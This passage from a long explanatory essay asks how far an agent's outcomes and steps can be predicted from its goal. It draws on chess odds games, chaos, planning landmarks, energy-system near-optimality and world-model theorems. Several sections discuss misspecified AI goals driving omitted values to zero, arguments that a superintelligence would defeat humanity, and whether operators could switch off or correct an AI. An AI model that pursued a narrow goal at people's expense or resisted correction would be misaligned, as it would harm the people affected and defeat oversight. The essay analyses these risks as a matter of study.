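Thinking time matters about as much as the missing piece. The engine, playing without a rook, did slightly better in fast games against some of the world's best players than against players rated about 550 points lower who had hours to think. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games a human needs a rating of about 2400 to score half the points against an engine without a rook, and about 2600 against one without a knight. Someone who knew only that the engine was superhuman could not predict who would win these games.

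In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore its engine over 30 fast games in which the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. The organizers then added one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose fast-game rating is above 2700, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. The engine's performance fell by more than 100 rating points at the slower speed, although its opponents had also gained experience by then.

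Experts had underestimated what was attainable. A master with an extra rook would once have expected to beat any opponent in a slow game. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a fast match 14–2 to an engine playing without a knight. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected a missing rook to make more difference than it did, and was surprised to lose that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5.

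These games also show that whether a policy is near-optimal depends on the opponent. After giving up a rook, the engine would lose to a perfect opponent whatever it played, so all its moves are equally good. Against people, some moves are much better than others, and Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* discusses why the engine makes moves that look wrong by ordinary standards. The engine can also misjudge its opponent's strength. In Jerusalem, it played as though each opponent were good enough to score half the points, and so allowed early draws by repetition. Weaker players took these draws, so the engine probably drew games it could have won.

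### Chance and chaos

Chance can limit p* for any agent, however intelligent. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, describes an idealized machine with three discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. If two balls approach a disc on almost the same line, its curved edge sends them off at slightly different angles, and the distance between their paths grows at least fivefold by the next disc. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc. Quantum mechanics rules out a more precise launch, so any bounces after about the twelfth depend on luck.

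Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to the flippers. p* is therefore high for a goal of a good score, even though it is tiny for a goal of thirty bounces on the same machine.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses limits of this kind to question the assumption that a superintelligence would greatly outperform people in almost every domain. A commenter on LessWrong replied that a capable system would look for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a similar reply, accepting that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead but denying that such limits would stop an AI from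 outsmarting humanity. Both replies seem right about goals that an agent can reach in many ways, but they don't apply when the goal is to bring about one particular result of a chaotic process.

An agent may also be able to control motion that it couldn't have predicted. Dubé and Després recall in *The Control of Dynamical Systems* that in 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson called chaos uncontrollable, arguing that small disturbances lead only to more chaotic motion. In 1990, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published a method for controlling it. As *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains, a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating orbits, all of them unstable. The controller chooses one and keeps the system on it with small adjustments. This works because the controller keeps observing and correcting, whereas the pinball player cannot touch the ball between the discs.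 To judge p* in a chaotic setting, a predictor therefore needs to know how often the agent can correct its course.

### What a known goal leaves open

Even if we are certain that Kasparov will win, we can predict little about the final position. He might win with or without queens on the board, in 25 moves or in 70. The p* − ε bound applies to the total probability of all successful outcomes and doesn't determine how likely each one is. To predict another feature of the result, such as the loss of the opponent's queen, we need to know that Kasparov would be noticeably less likely to win if the opponent kept the queen.

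This matters most when the predictor cares about things that the goal leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens to such things under certain assumptions. In their model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Increasing any feature uses up some of a limited resource that all the features share. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of the features, and it keeps changing the world until its score approaches the maximum.

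If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources for a feature that counts, so the state would not have been the best one for the robot.

A second theorem describes how bad the result can be for the person. The person's utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted feature can fall low enough and any large enough change to the world, in any direction, makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds for every incomplete goal of this type and every optimization method that approaches the maximum.

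Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and that none can fall below 0. A system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement will raise both to about 7.1 and reduce diversity and well-being to 0. Revenue plus engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1. The loss stops there because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0, and it could be unlimited only if the omitted features could get far worse.

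The theorems assume that the system approaches the best possible score, but the same example shows what happens if it can fall short by up to ε. At ε = 1, the system needs a score of at least 13.1. It can achieve this with diversity and well-being at about 2.6 each, for a total value of 18.4, or with both at 0. So near-optimal systems don't all eliminate diversity, but they all produce a total value of at most 18.4. Every near-optimal system leaves the designer worse off than at the start unless ε is at least 4.1, which is a large part of the best score.

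The assumption that everything competes for the same resources is strong. In the model, the robot never needs an omitted feature to improve one that counts. Real goals often depend on things they don't mention. For example, a taxi driver who is paid only for arrivals still has a reason to avoid a crash. The result also requires the goal to stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain if the robot leaves the omitted features unchanged. The person can also gain by updating the goal often enough to keep up with the changes, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or interfere with the updates.

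### How much a goal would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain, without using the idea of competing features. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. They define the *attainability* of an outcome as the highest probability of it that any policy can achieve, which is p* for that single outcome. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold v, which is at most the value of the best policy chosen without knowing the environment or what people want.

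Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let w be the average value to people when the agent optimizes the best goal chosen without any knowledge of their preferences, plus half a standard deviation. To keep the expected value at v or above, the goal must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

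bits of information about people's preferences. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the goal also has to identify safe alternatives.

The size of this requirement depends heavily on v, w and a. With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and a equal to one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with AI training data. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they have much more extreme values in mind. In their example of a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

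The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which Marklund and colleagues call a limitation. They extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where learning the value of one reveals the value of the rest of its group but nothing about other groups. Human preferences have more structure than this, since someone who doesn't want a blackout in one city is unlikely to want one in the next. The theorem gives good reason to think that a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one, but it doesn't establish how much information a real goal would need. Marklund and colleagues also prove that suitably limiting how hard an agent optimizes can let it do better than uninformed behaviour, even if its goal contains little information.

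### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can predict that a superintelligent AI would get what it wants and that humanity would not survive, even though they cannot predict the steps the AI would take.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, divides the work of intelligence into prediction, which means anticipating what will happen, and steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome. All predictions can be checked against the same reality. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If its reward were the probability it had assigned to the correct answer, it would earn 0.8 on average by claiming to be certain, but 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by answering honestly. If its reward were the logarithm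 of that probability, it would earn the most on average by answering honestly. Good predictors with the same information therefore tend to agree as they improve.

Steering has no such standard, because skill doesn't determine the goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. The supplement's summary is "Accuracy converges; steering does not." More computing power and data may correct an AI's false predictions, but they won't by themselves make it aim for what people want.

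In the bound, greater ability reduces ε and may raise p*, so success becomes more certain whatever the goal is. This supports the forecast that a superintelligence would achieve its goal if the goal is attainable. To conclude that everyone would die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that people would not survive the pursuit of most goals such a system might have. That claim depends on what very different goals have in common, especially the use of resources, and the contrast between prediction and steering does not establish it.

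The chess analogy also leaves out the ways people can intervene in an AI system. The supplement says that Stockfish will steer a game to checkmate whatever its human opponent does, "short of turning Stockfish off". A chess player can't do that within the rules, but the operators of an AI system might be able to, and they can also change its goal or limit its access to computers. The odds games suggest that people with advantages like these can defeat a much stronger opponent if they have enough time to use them. The games also show that experts can badly underestimate how large an advantage they need to be safe.

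The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* does not discuss the book, but it raises a more basic objection to treating AI as a separate species or as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argues that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. If this is right, the forecast of success doesn't apply to AI as a whole, because there would be no single agent pursuing an outcome of its own, and people would choose the goals and could change them.

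The supplement partly answers this view by arguing that even a system built only to make predictions would have to steer. To predict the physical world well, it may need to design experiments, obtain stronger magnets when the first ones are too weak, and decide which problems to think about first. This is a good reason to doubt that a very capable tool would lack goal-directed behaviour. But a system can plan an experiment without having a lasting goal of its own or resisting correction, so the argument does not show that people would lose control of it.

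## Steps and components that every good solution needs

If you know an agent's goal, you can sometimes predict a step it will take, because every successful plan requires that step. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions for reaching a goal, call such a step a *landmark*. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal.

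*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) gives the example of a box that must go from location B in one city to location E in another. Trucks carry boxes within a city, but only a plane can carry them between cities, and the first city's airport is at C. In every successful plan, the box is in a truck at some point, then at C, and then in the plane. A predictor with the map can predict all three without knowing which way the truck will drive or when the plane will leave.

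Landmarks describe only successful plans. If a problem has no solution, every fact is a landmark by this definition, because no successful plan omits it. The predictor therefore needs to know that the agent can reach the goal before drawing conclusions about the steps.

### How a program finds landmarks

Hoffmann and colleagues' program works back from the goal. The box can arrive at E only by coming off the plane, so "in the plane" becomes a candidate landmark. The plane can pick up the box at C or E, but the box cannot be at E before its first flight. The first loading must therefore happen at C, so "at C" becomes the next candidate. In general, the program looks at the earliest actions that could make a fact true and adds any condition that all of them require as a candidate.

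Looking only at the earliest actions uncovers landmarks the program would otherwise miss, but it can also produce false ones. In another of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, a traveller can get from A to D either through E or through B and C. The route through E takes fewer steps, so the program checks only that route and makes E a candidate.

The program then tests each candidate by deleting every action that would make it true and checking whether the remaining actions can still reach the goal. Without the road into E, the traveller can still go through B and C, so E is not a landmark. The box being in the plane is a landmark, because the box cannot leave the first city if no action can load it onto the plane.

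To make this check fast, the program assumes that nothing ever stops being true. A truck that has driven from B to C, for instance, counts as being in both places. If the goal can't be reached without the candidate even under these looser rules, the candidate must be a landmark under the real ones, as long as the program's description of the available actions is correct. But the program misses some landmarks, because the looser rules allow plans that would not really work.

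Producing a complete list of landmarks is as hard as planning itself. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. Deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is also PSPACE-complete.

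Recognising every landmark in a planning problem is at least as hard as telling whether a problem is solvable. To see why, suppose we add a helicopter that can always take the agent straight to the goal. Boarding the helicopter is a landmark exactly when the original problem had no solution, so a quick way to recognise every landmark would also give us a quick way to tell whether any problem is solvable. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't rule out a predictor that finds the obvious landmarks of an ordinary problem.

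Some requirements leave the agent a choice. If the first city has two planes, the box must travel in one of them, but either will do, so neither is a landmark by itself. Planning researchers call "in plane 1 or in plane 2" a *disjunctive landmark*. A program that looks only for single facts would find no landmark between the airport and the destination, even though it is just as certain as before that the box will fly.

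### What good plans need beyond landmarks

Landmarks are requirements of every plan that works, including very wasteful ones, so near-optimal plans may have further requirements. At the estuary described earlier, being on the far bank is a landmark for every trip. Crossing the bridge is not a landmark, because the ferry and the sands also lead across. But every driver who picks a single route and stays within 3 points of the best value crosses the bridge. To find these extra requirements, we delete the actions that achieve a candidate and check whether the best remaining plan falls short of the best value by more than the tolerance. The test for ordinary landmarks only checks whether any plan remains.

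The same difference applies to the order of steps. In any successful plan, the box must be at C before it is in the plane. It also makes sense to load the box into the truck before driving to C, since otherwise the truck has to come back for it. Planning researchers call this a *reasonable order*. A wasteful agent can ignore such an order, and sometimes even a perfect agent has to. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, forcing a program to obey these orders rules out every solution. A predictor who expects an efficient agent never to undo its own work will therefore be wrong about this puzzle.

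When actions have uncertain results, a landmark is a condition that is true at some point in every successful run, whatever policy the agent follows (*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025). An agent that misses a landmark, even by bad luck, therefore misses the goal. To find landmarks, Chan, Roberts and Nau replace each uncertain action with a separate certain action for each possible result, then use the ordinary methods. They prove that every landmark of this simplified problem is also a landmark of the original.

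Every success passes through each landmark, so an agent reaches each landmark at least as often as it succeeds. A near-optimal agent that cares only about success succeeds with probability at least p* − ε, as shown earlier, so we can predict that it will reach each landmark with at least that probability.

The forecast covers whether the agent will reach the landmark, but not how. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two states satisfy the same landmark, and an agent that greedily heads for the nearer one ends up with a worse solution. A good agent may therefore pass up an early chance to complete a necessary step.

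### Inferring the goal from the steps

An observer can also use landmarks to infer an agent's goal from its actions so far. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, tested this on problems from 15 domains, including parcel delivery, satellite observation and attacks on computer servers. Their program received a full description of the possible actions, the starting state, a list of candidate goals that included the true one, and some or all of the actions in a plan for the true goal. It found the landmarks for each candidate, estimated the share of those landmarks the agent had already reached, and chose the candidate with the highest share.

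One domain, Blocks-World, involves stacking blocks in a required arrangement, and each problem has about 20 candidate goals. Pereira and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, where the program returned every goal that scored within 20 percentage points of the top score.

| Share of actions observed | True goal has the top score | True goal is within 20 points of the top | Average number of goals within 20 points |
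|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.9% | 86.4% | 8.9 |
| 30% | 50.6% | 92.1% | 7.8 |
| 50% | 65.1% | 98.7% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 84.7% | 100% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |

A random guess would be right about 5% of the time, so 39.9% is a good result from an average of fewer than two observed actions. The 86.4% in the same row is less impressive than it looks, because nine goals picked at random from 20 would include the true one 45% of the time.

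The amount of a plan an observer needs to see depends on how many landmarks the candidate goals share. In the server-attack domain, which had 15 candidate goals, the true goal had the top score in 62.8% of problems when the program received 10% of the plan's actions and in 94.2% when it received 30%. The observed actions could come from any part of the plan, so these figures do not show how early an observer could recognise the goal. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, has few landmarks per goal, and Pereira and colleagues report lower accuracy there when the program received only a small fraction of the plan's actions.

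The experiment gave the program every action the agent could take and a list of possible goals that was guaranteed to include the true one. An observer of a real agent may lack this information. If the agent's goal isn't on the list, the program will still pick the closest candidate.

### Must-haves in energy systems

A plan can require components as well as steps. Energy planners can find the components that every affordable design needs by first calculating C*, the lowest possible cost of a system that meets demand. They then set a cost ceiling slightly above it, (1 + ε) × C*, and search the designs under that ceiling for the one that uses the least of a given technology and the one that uses the most.

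The search finds the minimum and maximum amount of each technology, such as wind power, across all near-optimal designs. A technology is a *must-have* if its minimum is above zero and a *must-avoid* if its maximum is zero. Because these models use linear equations, any blend of two near-optimal designs is also near-optimal, so every amount between the minimum and the maximum occurs in some near-optimal design.

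Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied this to a model of Europe's electricity supply with 100 locations and a year of weather and demand at two-hour intervals. The cheapest system with no carbon emissions cost €246 billion a year. The table shows what a design can do without as the cost ceiling rises, with capacities in gigawatts (GW). Each entry is possible on its own, but they are not all possible together.

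| Extra cost allowed | What a zero-emission design can omit |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 200 GW of onshore wind, or about 150 GW of offshore wind |
| 1% | A third of the solar capacity |
| 4% | All onshore wind |
| 7.5% | All offshore wind |
| 10% | All solar panels |

Even when designs can cost up to 10% more than the cheapest one, they all have more than 500 GW of wind power in total, which is two thirds of the amount in the cheapest design. Every design also has some hydrogen storage and a somewhat stronger transmission grid, but batteries are optional. A design can leave out either onshore or offshore wind, but not both.

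The prediction's level of detail also matters. For systems that cut emissions by 95%, Neumann and Brown found that any one country could give up any one generation or storage technology and the total cost would stay within 5% of the minimum, because its neighbours could make up the difference. We could therefore confidently predict that an efficient planner will build a lot of wind power in Europe, but not that it will build any in Denmark.

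Estimates of how much new offshore wind Europe needs differ between models. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (Dubois, Dumas and colleagues, 2023) cites Dubois and Ernst's earlier finding that Europe needs at least 200 GW to stay within 10% of the lowest cost. In Neumann and Brown's model, Europe needs none, even to stay within 7.5%. Both pairs of researchers searched for the true minimum under a cost ceiling, so the difference must come from their models' assumptions about things like costs, sites and alternatives. Someone who relied on only one of the models would not see that the result depends on these assumptions.

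Dubois and colleagues studied Belgium's energy supply, including heat and transport, and considered both the cost of the system and the energy needed to build and run it. They found that no single energy resource was essential but that Belgium depended heavily on imported energy as a whole, so the informative requirement again applies to a group of options.

Must-haves also depend on prices that the predictor may not know. A follow-up paper, *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021), varied the costs of wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage across the range of current projections and solved more than 50,000 versions of the problem. About 600 GW of wind and at least 30% more transmission capacity seemed essential at any of these costs. But when designs could cost up to 8% more than the optimum, a quarter of the cost projections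 allowed one without hydrogen storage, because batteries were exceptionally cheap.

The upper limits also changed. In the first study, the transmission grid could not quite double without raising costs more than 10% above the minimum, but in the follow-up it could triple with costs within 8% of the minimum. A planner who used the first model to rule out anything beyond a doubling would have been wrong.

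### How a sample of good designs can mislead

Searching for the minimum and maximum amount of each technology gives the correct range for that technology, but little information about combinations. To study these, researchers usually generate a few dozen or a few hundred different near-optimal designs and look for patterns. A pattern that holds in every design they found may still fail in one they did not find, so a sample can only disprove that a feature is shared.

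Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, measured how much such samples miss. They used a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, allowed costs up to 10% above the minimum, and tracked the capacities of six electricity technologies. Their method, also named ORACLE, bounds the near-optimal set from inside and outside. The inner region contains all blends of the designs found so far, which are certain to be near-optimal. The outer region contains every design the calculations have not yet ruled out.

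In each round, ORACLE picks the point in the outer region that is farthest from the inner one and finds the near-optimal design closest to it. The inner region then grows to include this design. If the chosen point was not near-optimal, the outer region shrinks to exclude it. The true near-optimal set always lies between the two, so the largest distance from the outer region to the inner one limits the error. ORACLE reduced this distance to 1 GW in 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of five established methods got below 1 GW in 200 rounds.

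Some of the missed designs would have changed the conclusions. A design with large amounts of wind, solar and gas power was near-optimal, but an older method, Hop-Skip-Jump, missed it. From that method's sample, a reader could have concluded that a system with a lot of wind power should have no gas or solar power. Another method found the true minimum and maximum of every technology and then searched at random, but it still missed designs with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas.

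The outer region is the more useful of the two for prediction, because if every point in it has a feature, then every near-optimal design has that feature, even if nobody has listed the designs. Turan and colleagues' method works because blends of good designs are also good designs. That isn't true of many other problems, such as route planning, where a route halfway between a bridge and a ferry crossing is unusable.

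### Long plans with a common middle

Economists have found a different kind of shared feature in plans for long-term growth. According to the *turnpike theorem*, under certain conditions, long growth paths with different endpoints stay close to the same route for most of the time. In 1958, Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared such plans to a long drive on a turnpike, or toll motorway. If the drive is long enough, it is best to join the motorway, even if it is out of the way, and leave it near the destination. Drivers with different starting points and destinations will therefore spend most of their journeys on the same road.

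An example shows why this holds for approximately optimal paths too. Suppose a factory makes its highest annual profit with 50 machines. It now has 20, and its owner must hand it over with 80 at the end of the plan. Expanding to 50 machines costs 10 units of profit, and expanding from 50 to 80 at the end costs another 20. The owner can therefore choose a plan that loses 30 units in total compared with earning the highest profit every year, no matter how many years the plan covers.

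The best plan loses at most 30 units, and a plan within ε = 10 of it loses at most 40. Suppose that each year with fewer than 45 or more than 55 machines loses at least 2 units. A near-optimal plan can then include at most 40/2 = 20 such years. In a 50-year plan, the factory spends at least 30 years near the best size, and in a 500-year plan, at least 480. More generally, if the moves to and from the best state cost C in total, and each period far from that state loses at least g, then the number of such periods is at most

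(C + ε)/g

This is the earlier ε/g bound on costly actions with the cost of the endpoints added. The bound doesn't depend on the plan's length, so the share of time near the best state approaches 100% as the plan gets longer. A different starting or final size changes C but not the best size.

Real economies are more complicated, because a country can consume more for a few years by letting its factories wear out. General proofs use a method that Roy Radner introduced in 1961, which puts a price on capital so that using it up counts as a loss. They also need an assumption such as diminishing returns to guarantee that staying away from the best route always causes a loss. If people discount the future heavily, the theorem can fail, and the best path may cycle instead of settling down.

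The approximate version also doesn't specify when a path leaves the common route. An exactly optimal path typically leaves it only near the beginning and the end, but a near-optimal path can also leave it in the middle, as long as the total loss stays within the limit. The predictor can make a forecast without knowing the starting point or the destination, provided the plan is long enough and the predictor has a correct idea of the best steady state.

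### Options that the predictor does not know about

All these methods start from a list of what the agent can do. If the list is incomplete, even a perfect calculation can give the wrong answer. Suppose the list omits a helicopter that can pick up the box at B and fly it to E. The box can then reach E without ever being in a truck, at C or in the plane, so all three landmarks are false. The program's test would not reveal the mistake, because deleting the known ways of flying does not show that the helicopter exists.

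The European results have the same weakness. Neumann and Brown acknowledge that the follow-up left out nuclear power, geothermal energy, biomass and concentrating solar power, among others, to keep the calculations manageable. In their first model, electricity from the cheapest zero-emission system cost about €78 per megawatt-hour, so the 10% ceiling was about €86. If an omitted technology could reliably supply all of Europe for €80, a system without wind power would be within the 10% ceiling.

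But the new technology might also lower the cost of the best mix. If the best mix then cost €70, the new ceiling would be €77, and the system without wind would no longer qualify. Leaving out an option can therefore make something look essential when the option would provide a way to avoid it, or make a plan look near-optimal when the option would make it too expensive by comparison. The second mistake cannot happen with landmarks, because adding an option can only create more successful plans, which may remove landmarks but never adds any.

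A predictor who wants a reliable list of landmarks should therefore include doubtful options in the model. If an option turns out not to exist, the predictor will have missed some landmarks but will not have invented any. For near-optimal plans, the predictor has to treat doubtful options in two different ways. Let A be the value of a plan that the predictor knows will work. Let B be an upper limit on the value of any plan without the feature, including plans that the predictor has never thought of. Every near-optimal plan has the feature if

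A − B > ε

Establishing B is much harder than establishing A, which takes only one workable plan. At the estuary, the coast road gives A = 100, so with ε = 3 the predictor must show that no plan that avoids the bridge is worth 97 or more. This requires an argument that covers every possible way across, such as a limit on how fast anything can cross the water. Knowing that the ferry is worth 96 is not enough, because the driver may have a friend with a faster boat.

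This is a serious problem for anyone predicting a more capable agent, because such an agent is more likely to know of options that the predictor has missed. The most reliable forecasts are based on constraints that apply to every option. If the box goes by helicopter, "the box will pass through C" is false, but "the box will leave the first city" is true whatever the means of transport. The broader forecast is more likely to be right but less useful to someone deciding where to put a guard.

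An observer can sometimes tell from the agent's behaviour that their list of options is incomplete, for example if the box reaches E without having been at C. But until the box arrives, an agent that hasn't reached a landmark yet looks the same as one that has found a way around it.

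## What a near-optimal agent must respond to and know

Landmarks are steps that every successful agent takes. Good agents can also depend on the same information, because some facts affect the best choice so much that no agent can do well while ignoring them.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study such dependence in *Agent Incentives* using a *causal influence diagram*, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some points are the agent's decisions, some are utilities (the quantities it tries to maximize), and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that fact before deciding.

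In one example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The program observes each applicant's school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

A policy responds to a variable if changing the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. A variable has a *response incentive* if all optimal policies respond to it, so the response is a feature that all near-optimal policies share when the tolerance is zero.

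We can test for a response incentive using only the diagram. We first delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that can reveal nothing about the utility beyond what the agent's other observations already reveal. If no path of arrows then leads from the variable to the decision, the variable has no response incentive, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If there is a path, the variable has a response incentive for at least some probabilities and utilities that fit the diagram.

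In the university's diagram, the arrow from gender disappears and the arrow from high school stays. This leaves a path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the program can have an incentive to respond to race even though it never observes race. If the program could not observe the high school, this path would not exist.

A predictor can therefore use the diagram to rule out a response incentive without knowing any numbers. But the diagram has to be correct, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how strong an incentive is.

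### Useful information that an agent can ignore

The strength of the incentive matters when the agent is less than perfect. Suppose that wind closes the estuary bridge on one day in twenty. A driver who finds it closed must turn back and take a later ferry, which makes the trip worth only 56. A radio bulletin announces closures. A driver who listens gets 100 on open days and 96 on closed days, by taking the usual ferry, which averages 99.8. A driver who never listens does best by taking the coast road every day, which averages 97.8.

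The bulletin is therefore worth 2 points, which is the margin of the feature "responds to the bulletin". At ε = 3, a near-optimal driver may ignore the bulletin altogether. At ε = 1, every near-optimal driver responds to it, but a driver could still disregard half of the closures, losing 1 point on average.

The bulletin is worth so little only because closures are rare. As with the shortcut in fog, the average loss is small even though each mistake causes a large one. An agent that ignores the bulletin when the bridge is closed loses 40 points.

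### What adapting to change requires

A driver can heed one bulletin while knowing very little, but an agent that does well after many different changes to its environment must know how each change affects its goal. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition that the agent must know what directly influences its utility, then what influences those things, and so on.

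Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. It concerns an agent whose decision does not affect its environment, such as a doctor judging which patients are at high risk. An experimenter can alter any variable in the environment, or choose between several alterations at random. The agent is told what the experimenter changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. Its *regret*, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable, must stay within δ after every such change.

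If the regret is always zero, the agent's decisions determine a complete causal model of everything that influences the utility, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

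The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. For example, suppose that treating an ill patient is worth 1, treating a healthy one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. A perfect doctor treats a patient when the probability of illness is above one half. We want to know what the doctor's choices imply about the illness's usual frequency, p. We ask what the doctor would do on a ward where a randomly chosen share q of patients certainly has the illness and the rest have it at the usual rate. If the doctor starts treating at q = 0.375, then

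0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

so p is 0.2. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch when the overall probability is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so p could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28. Halving the regret halves this range. In the general theorem too, the error is proportional to the regret when the regret is small, though the recovered model may omit weak causal links.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot. The requirement that the agent perform well after every possible local change is harder to relax. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove it.

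### What long tasks require

An agent may also have to handle many goals in an environment that stays the same. In *General agents contain world models* (titled *General agents need world models* in the conference version), Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what such an agent must have learned. They define a *world model* as an approximation of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

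They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and does not choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate.

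An observer can recover a probability by giving the agent goals that make it bet on an outcome. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door ten times, and each push has a 0.3 probability of opening it. Before pushing, the robot presses a red or a green button. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Its choice of button reveals which result its policy treats as more likely.

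The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. A perfect robot therefore presses green when k is 2 and red when k is 3. An observer who sees it switch at 3 estimates the probability as 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might press red at k = 2, because 38% is more than 0.6 times the 62% chance that the door opens more than twice. The estimate would then be 0.2. More pushes would give a finer estimate but make the task longer.

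If p is the true probability, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for p = 0.2.

| Longest task, in sub-goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| 1,001 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.057 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

By this measure, task length matters more than reliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on tasks with 10,001 sub-goals must have a slightly more accurate model than one that achieves nine tenths of that rate on tasks with 1,001.

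The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be almost five times that probability, so the agent may behave as though the event were impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer tasks. So failing at a few goals doesn't necessarily ruin the estimate, at least in a small environment.

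### Short-sighted agents

The result fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that observing even a perfect agent of this type gives no useful limits on any of the probabilities. If pushing the door is more likely to open it than pulling, the agent pushes, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, because it needs to know only which action is better. The robot with the buttons has to compare a total over many pushes with a number the observer chooses, and this comparison reveals the probability.

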